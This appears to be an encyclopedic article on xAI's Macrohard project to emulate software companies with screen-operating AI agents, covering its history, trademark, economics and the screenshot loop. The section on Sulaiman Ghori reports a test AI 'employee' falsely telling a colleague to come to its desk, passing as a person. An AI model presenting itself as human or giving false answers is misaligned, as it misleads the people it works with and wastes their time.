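# Macrohard, xAI's project to emulate software companies with AI agents

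## What Macrohard is and who was behind it

Macrohard is a project to build AI agents that could together do all the work of a software company, from writing and testing programs to managing the business. Elon Musk announced it in August 2025 at xAI, his AI company. In February 2026 xAI made Macrohard one of its four divisions and put Toby Pohlen in charge of it. He left 16 days later, and by March the division had stalled. Its work passed to Digital Optimus, a joint effort with the carmaker Tesla, which Musk also runs. On 1 December 2026 the joint effort first showed the public Groktimus, a model that operates a computer in real time, and Musk had it play a game. *머스크, 게임하는 AI '그록티머스' 라이브 공개…테슬라·스페이스X AI 통합 가속* (함, 2026) reports that press coverage abroad raised the need to verify the technology. Musk has not yet shown a software company run by agents.

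### Language models, agents and computer use

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. It adds each prediction to the text and predicts again, and in this way it can produce an essay or a working computer program. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. xAI's Grok models are large language models, as are OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude. Many such models also accept pictures, so they can take in an image of a computer screen.

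An AI agent uses software tools to pursue a goal over many steps, whereas a chatbot answers a question and stops. The agent's model still only produces text, and a layer of ordinary software, which engineers call a harness, turns some of that text into actions. To fix a fault in a program, for example, the model outputs a request for a file, and the harness fetches it. The model then writes a change, and the harness runs the program's tests and returns any error messages so that the model can try again. This repeats until the tests pass or the agent stops without a fix. Long tasks are harder for agents than short ones because each step builds on the ones before, so an early mistake can spoil an hour of later work. In a multi-agent system, several agents share a job, often with one of them assigning tasks and checking the results.

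In computer use, an agent operates ordinary programs through the screen, mouse and keyboard, as a person would. In the simplest version, the harness sends the model a screenshot, the model replies with an instruction such as "click at this position" or "type this name", and the harness carries it out and takes a new screenshot. The alternative is an API, which lets one program send commands to another without using the screen. Changing a customer's address may take a single command through an API, but through the screen the agent has to open the program, find the search box, pick the right customer from several with similar names, click on the address, type the new one, save it and check that the save worked.

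Operating software through the screen is slower and more error-prone, but it works, at least in principle, with any program a person can use, including old office software that has no API. Macrohard relied on this approach from the start because Musk wanted agents to try out new software the way a customer would.

### xAI, SpaceX and Tesla

Musk founded xAI in March 2023 with 11 researchers and announced it publicly that July. It released Grok in November 2023 and bought the social network X, formerly Twitter, in March 2025. When xAI launched, Fortune (2023) counted it as the sixth company Musk oversaw and said he had long borrowed engineers from one company to help at another. Tesla and SpaceX even shared a vice president of materials engineering. This history makes Macrohard's later move towards Tesla seem less strange than it would at most companies.

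On 2 February 2026 SpaceX bought xAI in an all-stock deal that valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, according to a Reuters story reposted in LexisNexis' *Artificial Intelligence*. In May Musk said that xAI would cease to exist as a separate company and would become SpaceX's AI division. The name SpaceXAI dates from that month, with a US trademark application dated 6 May (USPTO, 2026). In August the language model Grok 4.6 came out under the new name (SiliconANGLE, *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities*, 2026). So did Grok Bot, whose agents each have their own "computer" and work around the clock, according to Knudsen's *SpaceX AIs nye KI-agenter kommer med egen «datamaskin» og jobber hele tiden* (2026).

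Musk announced the third name on 4 October 2026, saying that SpaceXAI would become SpaceXSI. Chu (2026) explained in *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive* that "SI" stands for "super intelligence", a term that President Donald Trump wanted people to use instead of "artificial intelligence". Musk gave no date for the change, according to Reuters' *Elon Musk Says He Will Rename SpaceXAI To SpaceXSI* (2026). However, an official X account for "SpaceX Super Intelligence" existed by the time of the Groktimus showing, which suggests that the new name had come into use. xAI, SpaceXAI and SpaceXSI are successive names for one business.

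Tesla has remained a separate listed company. It develops the humanoid robot Optimus, after which Digital Optimus is named, and designs the AI4 chip that runs the driving software in its vehicles. In January 2026 it agreed to invest about $2 billion in xAI, before Musk declared the two companies' agent projects to be one. SpaceX went public on 12 June, according to a photo caption in KSL's *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI*. The joint project has since involved two listed companies with the same chief executive but different shareholders, so a gain for one company's shareholders is not automatically a gain for the other's. The Groktimus showing revived talk of merging Tesla and SpaceX.

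### How the project began

The name is older than both the project and xAI. Musk posted "Macrohard >> Microsoft" on 25 October 2021 and shared the post again on 19 July 2024 after a global outage of Microsoft systems, according to NDTV. Neither post indicated a plan. The name is a pun that replaces "micro" and "soft" with their opposites.

On 13 July 2025, Musk wrote on X that xAI was creating a "multi-agent AI software company", in which Grok would start hundreds of specialised agents. Some would write code, and others would generate or interpret images and video. The system would imitate people using the software inside virtual machines (simulated computers that run on a real one) and keep going "until the result is excellent". Musk called this "a macro challenge and a hard problem" and invited readers to guess the company's name. Many guessed correctly, according to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s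 New Software Company Is the Opposite of Microsoft*.

This short post contains more engineering detail than the announcement that followed. It describes a cycle of building, trying out and revising, in which agents act as both programmers and customers. It does not explain how the system would judge that a result was excellent. This is a serious gap, because checking whether customers would want a program is much harder than automatically testing whether it runs.

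xAI applied for the trademark on 1 August, and the press noticed before Musk said anything more. Mezha's *xAI has filed for the trademark MacroHard* connected the application with the July post and suggested that the name might be for a new AI company. The announcement came on Friday 22 August. Musk invited people to join xAI and help build "a purely AI software company called Macrohard", and added: "It's a tongue-in-cheek name, but the project is very real!" The reasoning took one sentence, which held that AI should be able to simulate companies like Microsoft because they make no physical hardware.

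The post did not mention products, customers or a schedule. When a user asked Grok to explain the project, it answered that AI would replicate a company's whole operation "from coding to management". It also listed what Macrohard would sell, including agents for coding, image generation and workflow automation, and Quartz quoted the list. That list deserves little weight, because Grok could have written it from its owner's posts without access to a real business plan.

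Macrohard probably began as a project inside xAI, though at first it was unclear whether it was a separate company. Quartz called it "yet another company", and TechFinitive's *Macrohard* reported that somebody had incorporated a "Macrohard Ventures" that month. But Musk was recruiting for xAI, and xAI's legal entity, X.AI LLC, applied for the trademark. The decision to make Macrohard a division six months later also fits this account.

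xAI has also used the name for a building. Fortune (2026) reported that the company would spend $20 billion on a data centre in Mississippi called MACROHARDRR, its third in the greater Memphis area. The data centre is a separate thing from the agent project.

### The trademark

The US application, serial number 99314877, covers two trademark classes. Class 9 is for downloadable software, and class 42 is for software used online and for related research. The class 9 list has 22 entries. It starts with software for "the artificial production of human speech and text" and "agentic artificial intelligence", then covers chatbots, translation, image editing, video generation, data mining, writing and running code, and making and playing video games.

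Only three of the 22 entries clearly describe agents. The most detailed covers "autonomous large language models for performing tasks, managing workflows, and interacting with digital systems", which is close to what Musk had in mind. Another entry covers software that simulates human reasoning for uses such as legal analysis and strategic planning, which might, at a stretch, include the work of managers. Most of the rest could apply to any chatbot company. Companies usually draft such lists broadly to keep their options open, so the list is weak evidence of what xAI meant to build.

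According to the filing history in TrademarkDir's *MACROHARD Trademark*, xAI amended the application in October 2025, an examiner took it up on 16 December, and six days later the USPTO sent a "non-final action", a letter setting out legal problems that the applicant must resolve before the office will register the mark. According to USPTO guidance, the problems can be small, such as a vague description of goods, or large, such as a likely confusion with an existing trademark. Because the name is a joke about Microsoft, an objection over confusion is more likely, but the filing history does not give the examiner's grounds. The application was still pending in February 2026.

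xAI meanwhile sought protection abroad. It obtained an international registration on 30 January 2026, two days before the end of the six-month period in which an applicant can carry its original filing date over to other countries. Britain's UK Intellectual Property Office's *Trade Mark Journal No.2026/021* (2026) published the mark on 22 May with X.AI LLC as owner and 1 August 2025 as the priority date. Publication there gives other businesses a chance to object. xAI was therefore still pursuing the name, or at least had not withdrawn it, two months after the division stalled. In Australia somebody else has the word: IP Australia's *Trade mark 2605898* records that an individual, Shek Ho Lee, filed for MACROHARD in November 2025 and secured registration on 29 June 2026, for goods that include building automation systems.

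By March 2026, xAI had set up a Macrohard division and put someone in charge of it. *Microsoft vs Macrohard... Musk just went there*, a newsletter published that month, therefore slightly overstated the case when it said the trademark filing had been the only hard evidence of Macrohard's existence until that week. It also noted, more accurately, that there had been no public demonstration, so outsiders still couldn't examine the software seven months after Musk called the project "very real".

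### Main dates

- **1 August 2025:** xAI applies to register MACROHARD as a US trademark.
- **22 August 2025:** Musk announces Macrohard on X.
- **2 February 2026:** SpaceX buys xAI.
- **February 2026:** xAI makes Macrohard one of its four divisions under Toby Pohlen, who leaves after 16 days.
- **11 March 2026:** Musk declares Macrohard and Tesla's Digital Optimus to be one joint project.
- **May 2026:** Musk says that xAI will cease to be a separate company, and the name SpaceXAI comes into use.
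- **11 August 2026:** SpaceXAI releases Grok Bot in beta.
- **4 October 2026:** Musk says that SpaceXAI will become SpaceXSI.
- **1 December 2026:** The joint project shows Groktimus in public for the first time.

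## The argument that AI can simulate a software company

Musk has argued for Macrohard mostly in short remarks. In an August 2025 post, he based the argument on Microsoft making no physical hardware. He gave xAI's staff a broader version in February 2026, saying that the most valuable companies in the world have digital output and that it should be possible to "completely emulate any company where the output is digital". At the same meeting, Pohlen said the agent that would do this would be able to do anything on a computer that a human can, including using advanced engineering and medical tools, according to the transcript in *Elon Musk Reveals xAI's Insane Supercluster & SpaceX Moon Mission Secrets* (2026).

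Put together, these remarks make an argument with four premises:

1. A software company's output is digital.
2. Its staff produce that output by working at computers.
3. An agent that can do anything a person can do at a computer can fill any post in the company.
4. Filling every post reproduces the company.

If all four premises are true, anyone who has such an agent can reproduce any software company. Musk explicitly stated only that the output is digital. His conclusion also requires that the staff do their work at computers and that a company amounts to its filled positions, but he stated neither.

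Such an agent may not exist yet. In February 2026 Musk told the Dwarkesh Podcast that he would be surprised if nobody had solved "digital human emulation" by the end of the year. Pohlen acknowledged at the staff meeting that this was one of the last few areas where AI was "significantly worse than humans".

Musk usually qualifies the conclusion. The August post began with "in principle", and he used the phrase again in March 2026, when he said that the joint project with Tesla could emulate "the function of entire companies", according to eWeek's *Elon Musk Unveils ‘Macrohard,’ an AI Built to Replace Software Companies* (2026). The phrase does not specify the cost or time required. On the podcast, however, he said without this qualification that a human emulator could create "one of the most valuable companies in the world overnight", with access to trillions of dollars of revenue.

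His examples there use a very broad definition of digital output. He said that Nvidia sends files to Taiwan, Apple sends files to China, and Microsoft has other companies make the Xbox. But Apple's customers pay for phones, and the files are worth so much only because factories turn them into something people want to buy. Digital output also doesn't guarantee that the staff work at computers. A map publisher sells only data, for example, but someone has to drive the streets to collect it.

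### Three meanings of "emulate"

In computing, an emulator is a program that makes one machine behave like another, so that a laptop can run a game written for an old console. It works if it gives the same outputs as the original machine for the same inputs. A company has no such simple test, and Musk's remarks could refer to at least three different achievements.

**Copying the product** means writing a program that does what the original does. This requires the output to be digital and the agents to be good at writing and testing software. They don't have to replace the sales team or the lawyers, so copying could work even if most of premises 2 and 3 and all of premise 4 were false. It is the least speculative of the three because AI-written clones of some commercial programs already exist.

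**Doing the staff's work** means that agents carry out employees' current tasks. This depends on premises 2 and 3, that the work happens at computers and that agents can do the jobs. It doesn't require a new company. Microsoft, for example, could replace its own staff with agents and keep its customers, contracts and name.

**Reproducing the business** means ending up with a company that has customers and revenue like the original's. The argument for this needs all four premises, and it depends most on the claim that filling every post reproduces the company. That claim looks weak even when people fill the posts. Suppose an investor hired 223,000 capable people and gave them the job titles of Microsoft's 223,000 employees. The new company would have no customers and none of the $331.8 billion in revenue that Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report to US regulators, records for the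 year to June. Agents that did the work better couldn't close that gap, because the people in this example were already good enough at it.

Musk promises trillions in revenue from reproducing businesses, but most of what he and Pohlen have described is a way to do the work of a company's staff. An established company is better placed to profit from that because it already has customers.

### An accounting-software firm with 100 staff

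A hypothetical firm sells a bookkeeping and payroll program to 20,000 small businesses for $1,000 a year each. Its 100 employees might divide as follows, with managers counted in the function they manage.

| Function | Staff | Work on screen | Work off screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 35 | Writing the program, fixing faults, updating tax rates | Visiting customers to see how they keep their books |
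| Testing | 10 | Running sample accounts, checking payslips against tax tables | Watching real bookkeepers use the program |
| Support | 25 | Answering messages and calls, correcting accounts, issuing refunds | Very little |
| Sales | 20 | Writing to prospects, giving video demonstrations, preparing quotes | Trade fairs, and getting to know the accountants who recommend software |
| Legal | 3 | Drafting contracts, following changes in tax and privacy law | Appearing in court, giving advice that only a licensed lawyer may give |
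| Finance | 7 | Sending invoices, paying staff, forecasting cash | Taking responsibility for the accounts, winning over a bank or an investor |

Measured in hours, nearly all of this work happens on screen, so the premise that staff work at computers is nearly true. But only 45 of the 100 build or test the product. Real software companies have a similar balance. In June 2026, Microsoft had 77,000 of its 223,000 employees in product research and development, about a third, and 43,000 in sales and marketing. An agent that could only write code couldn't do most of the jobs at either company, which is why Macrohard needed computer use as well.

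The off-screen work takes few hours but can decide whether the firm survives. If the program applied last year's tax rate to the payrolls of 400 customers, an agent could find the fault, correct the rate, recalculate the payslips and write to everyone affected, all on screen. But somebody would still have to commit the firm's money to cover customers' penalties, persuade its insurer to pay and perhaps answer for the mistake in court. BTW Media describes the same danger at Intuit, which makes the bookkeeping program QuickBooks and the tax program TurboTax, saying that an out-of-date rule or a wrong category can "transfer work and liability back to the customer".

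So a post consists of tasks plus authority and responsibility, and an agent that does the tasks perfectly may still lack the other two. The law already reserves at least one post for people. Britain requires every company to have at least one human director, and Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, requires all directors to be human. The exception is narrow, since one person could be the sole director of a firm staffed by agents, but that director would owe legal duties for a great deal of work that no person had looked at.

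### Microsoft's hardware and data centres

Musk chose Microsoft as his example, but it is in some ways a bad one because it sells Surface computers and Xbox consoles and runs data centres on several continents.

Devices are the smaller difficulty. In the year to June 2026, Xbox brought in $21.8 billion and Windows and Devices $17.1 billion, together less than 12% of Microsoft's revenue. Hardware alone accounts for less, because those figures include games, subscriptions and Windows licences. Microsoft also says that it engages other manufacturers to produce its devices, which is more or less what Musk claimed. Windows Central's *“MACROHARD,” Elon Musk’s Microsoft AI clone, will be profoundly impactful* quotes a later post in which he described the goal as a company that can do "anything short of manufacturing physical objects directly". It would have other companies make the objects, as Apple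 does with its phones. A person can do most of the work of designing a device, choosing a factory and placing the order at a computer.

That reply works less well for data centres. Server products and cloud services, including Azure, are Microsoft's largest source of revenue. They brought in $129.4 billion, or 39% of the total, up from $79.8 billion two years earlier. Microsoft says its data centres depend on buildable land with permits, predictable energy, networking supplies and servers. Its capital spending reached a record $37.5 billion in the last quarter of 2025, according to a Bloomberg report that Ben Thompson quotes in Stratechery's *Microsoft and Software Survival*.

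An agent could negotiate the leases and order the servers, but it couldn't create the land or the electricity. SpaceX has large data centres and could build more, but that would take money and construction crews. The objection is therefore a serious one for emulating Microsoft, but it barely applies to emulating the accounting-software firm, which can rent its computing power by the hour.

### Trust, contracts and liability

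Many people in the software business think that customers pay for much more than code. Thompson made this case in February 2026, when investors were selling software shares for fear that AI would let companies write their own programs. He argued that most companies aren't good at making software and don't want to be. A finished program still needs security patches, new features and ongoing maintenance. Buyers also want support, regulatory compliance and connections to their other software.

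Thompson's argument is strong against customers writing their own accounting software, but weaker against Macrohard, which was supposed to supply maintenance and support as well as the software. Much of the additional work Thompson lists is also done at a computer.

Trust and liability are harder to supply. According to Constellation Research's *Intuit plots AI agent expansion in August with consumption model*, Intuit's chief executive, Sasan Goodarzi, has said that accuracy and compliance matter because a business is handing over its money and payroll. He told Fortune that Intuit's advantage was having a human who can be involved "to ensure it's done right". *Intuit learned to build AI agents for finance the hard way* concludes from the company's own agents that trustworthiness matters more than demonstrations of what an agent can do when mistakes have real consequences. The consultancy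 Bain found that customers would rather buy AI products from their existing suppliers, whom they trust, know to be secure and expect to last.

Switching software is itself risky because a company has to keep operating during the change. A firm that replaces its payroll program in the middle of the tax year, for example, still has to pay its employees on time. The historian of technology James Cortada compared moving a vital system to AI-generated code with "changing flat tires on a car driving at 60 miles an hour", according to PYMNTS's *AI Coding Agents Spark Selloff, but Enterprise Software Holds Its Ground*.

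Goodarzi has a commercial interest in this view, since Intuit sells the human help he recommends. Investors weren't reassured. Colvin (2026) reported in *Intuit was an AI pioneer. Why its stock became a SaaSpocalypse casualty* that Intuit was the worst-performing stock in the S&P 500 at the start of 2026. The falling share price is evidence of what investors feared, but it isn't evidence that Intuit's customers wanted to leave.

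Musk's best answer is an analogy he used on the podcast. He said "computer" was once a job, and companies filled skyscrapers with people doing calculations. A laptop with a spreadsheet now does far more than a whole building did, and having people calculate some of the cells by hand would make the result much worse. He likewise expects companies run purely by AI and robots to "vastly outperform" those with people in the loop. On this view, customers trust people to check the work only because the machines aren't yet reliable enough, and will later see the human checker as the weak point.

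The history is right, but the comparison makes today's agents seem more reliable than they are. A spreadsheet gives the same answer every time, and anyone can check its arithmetic. An agent deciding whether a payment is a business expense may give different answers on different days, and the right answer may be a matter of judgement. Spreadsheets also didn't remove the need for somebody to take responsibility, and a company's directors are still responsible when its accounts are wrong.

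Musk also has a more practical reply, which is to start with businesses that already accept outside contractors doing the work. He named customer service, which he put at roughly 1% of the world economy, or close to a trillion dollars. The agents would use the same programs as the contractors' staff, so there would be no system to migrate and Cortada's problem wouldn't arise. From there Musk would "march up the difficulty curve" to jobs such as designing chips.

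The contractor would still have to sign a contract and pay for its agents' mistakes, but a company can do this whether people or software do the work. It can offer compensation and buy insurance, and it can afford both if its agents rarely make expensive errors. Liability would then add expense and delay for an AI-run company, probably a lot in accounting, but it would not make such a company impossible.

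### User bases and private data

An exact copy of LinkedIn, Microsoft's professional network, would be almost worthless on its first day. People use LinkedIn because other people are on it, and its members bring in $19.8 billion a year for Microsoft. Having AI agents do every job at LinkedIn wouldn't bring those members to the copy.

Private data protects a company in a similar way. Goodarzi calls language models commodities, meaning that one is much like another, and in Semafor's *Why Intuit’s CEO thinks the market’s wrong on AI* he says that data is "the most important moat in all of this". The invented accounting firm holds the books of 20,000 businesses. Those records could help it guess how a bakery in Leeds should classify a new oven, because they include many other bakeries' oven purchases. A rival that copied the firm's program would not have those records.

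The strongest reply is that an agent may not need to copy the data. Law (2026), in *Elon Musk Says AI Will Simulate Entire Companies*, points out that software suppliers have spent years building connections to other programs, developing special ways of working and making it inconvenient for customers to leave. An agent that works through the screen needs no connection or permission from the supplier. The bakery's owner can give the agent a login, and it can read the books as an employee would. Law concludes that the supplier's protection wouldn't vanish overnight but would "look structurally different".

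This answers part of the objection, but the agent gets only one bakery's records, not the pooled records of 20,000 businesses. It can do the bakery's bookkeeping but lacks what the supplier has learned from its other customers. The owner must also decide what an agent with an employee's login is allowed to do. Law expects large buyers to care more about control and record-keeping than about raw ability.

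The bakery is still paying for the accounting program. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, used this point to argue that investors had misjudged software companies. According to Fortune (2026), he said that agents will use existing programs and so won't end the need for them. If Huang is right, a successful human emulator might be good for the companies that Macrohard was supposed to replace. Those companies could still lose their direct relationship with customers. Goodarzi accepts that some businesses may first come across Intuit through an OpenAI or Anthropic model, but he expects them to want Intuit's platform once they are established.

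### What happens to the price

Emulating a company also poses an economic problem, which gets worse the better the emulation works. If SpaceX can emulate an accounting-software firm cheaply, so can anyone else with an equally good agent, and Musk thinks others will have one. "Everyone's gonna do it by the way, not just us," he said on the podcast.

The invented firm earns $20 million a year from its 20,000 customers. Suppose ten emulated rivals appear with equally good programs and charge $100 instead of $1,000. If the firm matches that price and keeps every customer, its revenue falls to $2 million. The customers save $18 million a year at the owners' expense, and any owner who paid for the emulation in the hope of earning the original $20 million earns far less. Musk's trillion-dollar figure for customer service has the same flaw, because it measures the market at today's prices although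 he proposes to do the work "for a fraction of the cost".

Thompson compares this with what the internet did to newspapers. It let every paper reach the whole world at almost no cost, which looked like an opportunity but also put each paper in competition with all the others. By 2014 their advertising revenue, adjusted for inflation, had fallen back to its 1950s level. Thompson expects cheap code to have a similar effect on software companies. They will all be able to write "infinite software", so they will move into one another's markets.

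Steven Sinofsky's *Death of Software. Nah* (2026) makes the strongest reply. Sinofsky, who used to run Microsoft's Windows division, argues that the world is "nowhere near meeting the demand for what software can do". He points out that bank customers in 1995 had perhaps a thousandth of the choices and features they have now, and that software made the difference. If software were cheaper, people would use it for jobs that nobody automates today. The invented firm's price might fall by 90%, and it might then sell ten times as much. Sinofsky also expects knowledge of particular fields to become more valuable, which would help a firm that understands, say, payroll on building sites.

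Sinofsky is probably right that there will be more software, but the companies making it won't necessarily earn more. Newspapers gained readers while they were losing money. He accepts that some companies won't survive. His argument is about the industry as a whole, and it gives no special reason to expect a newcomer like Macrohard to succeed.

Another possible reply is that emulation won't be so cheap. Fast Company Middle East lists the costs of running agents beyond the model itself, including integration, monitoring, security, audits and the time people spend supervising and correcting them. It expects checking to cost more as agents take on more important work. High costs would keep prices up by keeping rivals out, but they would also remove the main reason for replacing the staff.

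Musk's business might still make money by selling the agents rather than the software. Thompson calls the companies that make AI models the "arms dealers" in the coming fight between software companies, and such suppliers can do well whoever wins. Selling agents would suit xAI's successor better than running a copy of Microsoft. But the company would need a better or cheaper agent than its rivals, because if Goodarzi is right that models are commodities, their prices will fall too. The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, pressed Musk on how xAI would win when every other laboratory was trying the same thing. Musk replied that he would follow Tesla's path to self-driving cars, with a computer screen in place of the road, and declined to say more.

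## The human emulator and how it was meant to work

To staff a company with agents, xAI first needed an agent that could do one person's job. Law quotes Pohlen calling it a "fully capable, real-time human emulator" at the February 2026 staff meeting. Pohlen had more than office work in mind, telling staff that "there should be rocket engines fully designed by AI", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Musk Unveils xAI Overhaul, Lunar AI Ambitions*. He and his colleagues described this digital worker in far more detail than the company it was meant to work in.

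Under Pohlen's definition, an agent needs two abilities. It has to operate programs, which means finding the right menu, filling in the form and noticing an error message. It also has to know what to do with them. An agent could find every button in a program for designing fuel pumps and still design a pump that cracks. By including advanced engineering and medical tools, Pohlen promised professional expertise as well as the ability to operate software.

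"Real-time" means that the emulator must also be fast enough to watch the screen continuously and react when something unexpected appears, as a person can. It needs this to answer a video call or stop a program that has started deleting the wrong files. xAI's initial design was poorly suited to this.

### The screenshot loop

Macrohard trained its agents on screenshots, according to Molla's *Tesla accelerates AI agent push as xAI’s Macrohard falters*, which drew on reporting by Business Insider. xAI hasn't published the details of its version, but agents of this kind all repeat the basic cycle of screenshot, instruction and new screenshot. Suppose the accounting-software firm from the previous section has an agent in its support team, and a customer is owed a $90 refund.

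1. The harness takes a picture of the screen and sends it to the model, along with the task and a record of the steps so far.
2. The model interprets the picture. It has to read the text, tell buttons from decoration and work out, for example, that the customer's account is open but the refund form isn't.
3. The model chooses one action and writes it out as text, such as an instruction to click 840 pixels from the left of the screen and 310 from the top.
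4. The harness makes the click, waits a moment for the billing program to respond and takes a new picture, which starts the loop again.

The refund might take 12 turns of this loop. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, tried Anthropic's early demonstration of the method. He asked the agent to go to his website and search for pelicans, and it did so on the first attempt, describing what it could see as it went. The test was forgiving because a web page mostly stays still and a mistaken search does no harm.

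### Where the loop breaks

The simplest problem is delay. If each turn takes three seconds, the refund takes 36 seconds, which few customers would mind. But the screen can change during those three seconds. A warning that the session is about to expire might open on top of the refund form, and the agent, still working from the old picture, would click the warning instead.

The agent can also miss a change completely. Many programs confirm an action with a message that disappears after a couple of seconds. If "Refund sent" appears and vanishes between two captures, the agent sees the same form before and after its click. It may reasonably conclude that the click failed and send a second refund. More frequent captures make this less likely but give the model more pictures to process, which takes time and computing power. A careful agent would open the customer's payment history before trying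 again, but this would take several more turns.

Small visual errors can also have serious consequences. A click a few pixels too low selects the next customer on the list, and a misplaced decimal point turns $90 into $900. Winsome Marketing's *xAI's Pixel-Driven AI* lists other sources of error, including changes of screen resolution, buttons that move, animations and lookalike buttons. The marketing firm ran no tests, but each of these problems follows from how the loop works.

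A long task gives an agent more chances to make these mistakes. If it gets each turn right 99% of the time, and one mistake ruins the job, it completes a 12-turn refund 89% of the time. It completes a 200-turn job, such as closing a small company's monthly accounts, only 13% of the time. With 99.9% accuracy on each turn, it completes the 200-turn job 82% of the time.

This calculation is too pessimistic about agents that can correct themselves. An agent that makes a mistake in one turn in 100, but notices and repairs nine in ten of those mistakes, does about as well as one with 99.9% accuracy. Recovery therefore matters as much as getting the click right. Some mistakes are harder to repair than others, since an agent can retype a misspelt name but can't always get back money it has sent to the wrong person.

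Businesses have had some of these problems with robotic process automation, an older technology that also operates programs through the screen but follows a fixed script. Law recalls that the scripts broke when a supplier changed a screen layout, and that a small industry grew up to repair them. A model that understands pictures can look for the refund button after the supplier moves it. But in February, Law considered it an open question whether such models were robust enough for large companies.

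### When an API or code works better

Suppose the firm has to refund 400 customers instead of one. Through the screen, this takes 4,800 turns of the loop, or four hours at three seconds each. Even an agent that gets 99.9% of turns right would make about five mistakes. With an API, the agent can write a short program that sends 400 commands, which might take under a minute to run. The billing system returns a definite success or failure for each command, so the agent doesn't have to look for a message that may have vanished. The agent can also test the program on one customer before running it on the rest.

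Using an API can also be risky. A mistake in that short program could send 400 wrong refunds before anybody noticed, whereas a person watching the screen might stop the slower agent after the first. But the firm can limit what an API accepts, for example by refusing any refund above $100. An agent with an employee's login can do whatever the employee is allowed to do. Law warns that such an agent may navigate a complicated program in ways that "silently break compliance and audit assumptions".

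Even when a program has an API, using the screen is better if the API lacks a function the agent needs. It is also better for testing the screen itself, because an agent that sent commands through the API would never discover, for example, that customers couldn't find the refund button.

xAI's team gave a broader reason for choosing the screen. According to Law, they told the staff meeting that between 80% and 95% of the world's software runs on a graphical interface, meaning one with windows and buttons. The figure makes the screen sound more necessary than it is, because a program can have both a graphical interface and an API. It also counts programs rather than hours of work, and one widely used program with a good API may matter more than a thousand obscure ones without.

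An agent can combine methods. It could export the customer list through an API, calculate the refunds in code and use the screen only for an old banking program. Macrohard's engineers worked partly this way. They told the meeting that they already used reasoning models by typing instructions at a command line, and called the models "a tremendous productivity boost". The screen-based emulator was still in development.

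### Sulaiman Ghori's account

Almost all public information about the emulator in use comes from Sulaiman Ghori, an engineer on the Macrohard team who talked about it for over an hour on the Relentless podcast in January 2026. He knew the project firsthand, but he was also promoting it, and xAI hasn't confirmed what he said.

Ghori said that xAI had begun testing emulators as employees inside the company. In eWeek's *Elon Musk’s xAI Is Testing ‘Employees’ That Aren’t Human* (2026), he recalls colleagues messaging him to say that "this guy on the org chart reports to you" and ask whether the "guy", who was an AI, was in that day. Rude Vulture's *xAI Ran Secret Tests Where AI Pretended to Be Human Employees* quotes another story, in which someone asked a virtual employee for help, was told "Yeah, sure. Come to my desk," and went there to find nothing.

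Such episodes are weak evidence that the emulators can do employees' jobs, because chatbots have for years been able to pass for people in short exchanges of messages. Rude Vulture nevertheless treats the episodes as a proof of concept for automating office work, and Myers, in *What Does the Future Hold After "Human Emulators"*, says they demonstrate "how readily the emulators can replace human workers". The invitation to a desk was also a mistake. The agent gave the answer an employee typically would, but it was false and wasted the time of the person who had asked for help.

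His most impressive claim was that xAI's core production APIs were being rebuilt by "one person with like 20 agents". IBTimes UK's *The 71-Minute Podcast that Cost an xAI Engineer his Job* quotes him as adding that the agents were "very good" and that the work was going well. These were more likely to be coding agents than emulators, as Myers calls them, because rebuilding an API means writing code and needs little use of a mouse. They may not have run on xAI's own models, since IBTimes UK also cites a report by the journalist Kylie Robison that xAI staff had been using Anthropic's models through the code editor Cursor until Anthropic cut them off that month. The claim is decent evidence that one engineer can direct many coding agents, but weak evidence that the human emulator worked.

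Ghori said that xAI had decided early on to build a model at least 1.5 times as fast as a person, and that the latest versions looked more like "8x maybe, maybe more". *Core Ideas*, a listener's published notes (liamzebedee, 2026), lists eight times as the target rather than the result. Ghori argued that nobody would wait ten minutes for a computer to do a five-minute job, but that customers would pay almost anything to have it done in ten seconds. That would be 30 times as fast as a person, well above the 8x he mentioned.

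It is also unclear what he was measuring. If a five-minute job includes one minute of waiting for programs to load, an agent that works eight times as fast as a person cuts the other four minutes to 30 seconds. The whole job then takes 90 seconds, which is just over three times as fast. Correcting mistakes would reduce the gain further.

To reach these speeds, xAI chose smaller models than its competitors, whose models spent longer reasoning. A smaller model processes each screenshot faster, so the screen has less time to change before the click, and the harness can capture it more often. According to the listener's notes, small models are also quicker to retrain, and the team sometimes produced several versions in a day. But small models generally have less knowledge and reason less well than large ones trained in the same way, which makes them a poor fit for an agent that is supposed to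 design rocket engines. The later design with Tesla is meant to address this by pairing a fast model with a slower one.

xAI was pursuing speed elsewhere as well. Winsome Marketing describes an outline by Shen Zhuoran of xAI in which Grok 5 would play games from raw video and respond within 150 milliseconds, compared with about 250 for a person. This concerned Grok 5 and not the emulator, but the article's objection applies to both. Most agents fail because they misunderstand what is on the screen, it argues, and clicking the wrong button quickly doesn't help.

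Ghori said that when an emulator kept making the same mistake, the team would watch footage of people doing the task and find "like 20 different steps" that the workers had forgotten to mention because they did them automatically. According to eWeek, he said this made it especially difficult to build AI workers for customers, and much of the work was still hands-on and customised. This could complicate the plan he described for a million emulators, because each new kind of job might need its own investigation.

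More encouragingly, Ghori said the team had just shown Musk "a few cases" in which the emulator perfectly completed tasks it had not been trained on. If it can do this regularly, the team won't need to study every job separately. However, a few successes are little evidence of how often it fails, and none of these accounts gives a success rate.

A few days after the interview came out, Ghori announced on X that he had left xAI. He had worked there for less than a year and had been recruiting for his team only days earlier. On the podcast he had also said that xAI used temporary permits, of the kind that travelling carnivals use, to build its data centres faster. Many people concluded that xAI had dismissed him for talking too freely, and IBTimes UK put that conclusion in its headline. But according to Business Insider's *10 quotes about xAI and Elon Musk from the engineer*, it wasn't clear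 whether the podcast had anything to do with his exit. xAI and Musk didn't comment, and Ghori didn't respond to Business Insider's questions.

### What the contractors recorded

One way to find the steps that people forget to mention is to record people at work. More than 600 outside contractors worked on such a project for xAI before the company paused it in February 2026, according to Digital Today. The contractors recorded their daily computer use so that the system could learn common office routines, eWeek reported. *Macrohard AI agent project by xAI reportedly stalled* (Aliyeva, 2026) mistakenly calls this a "data center project", but the contractors were producing training data.

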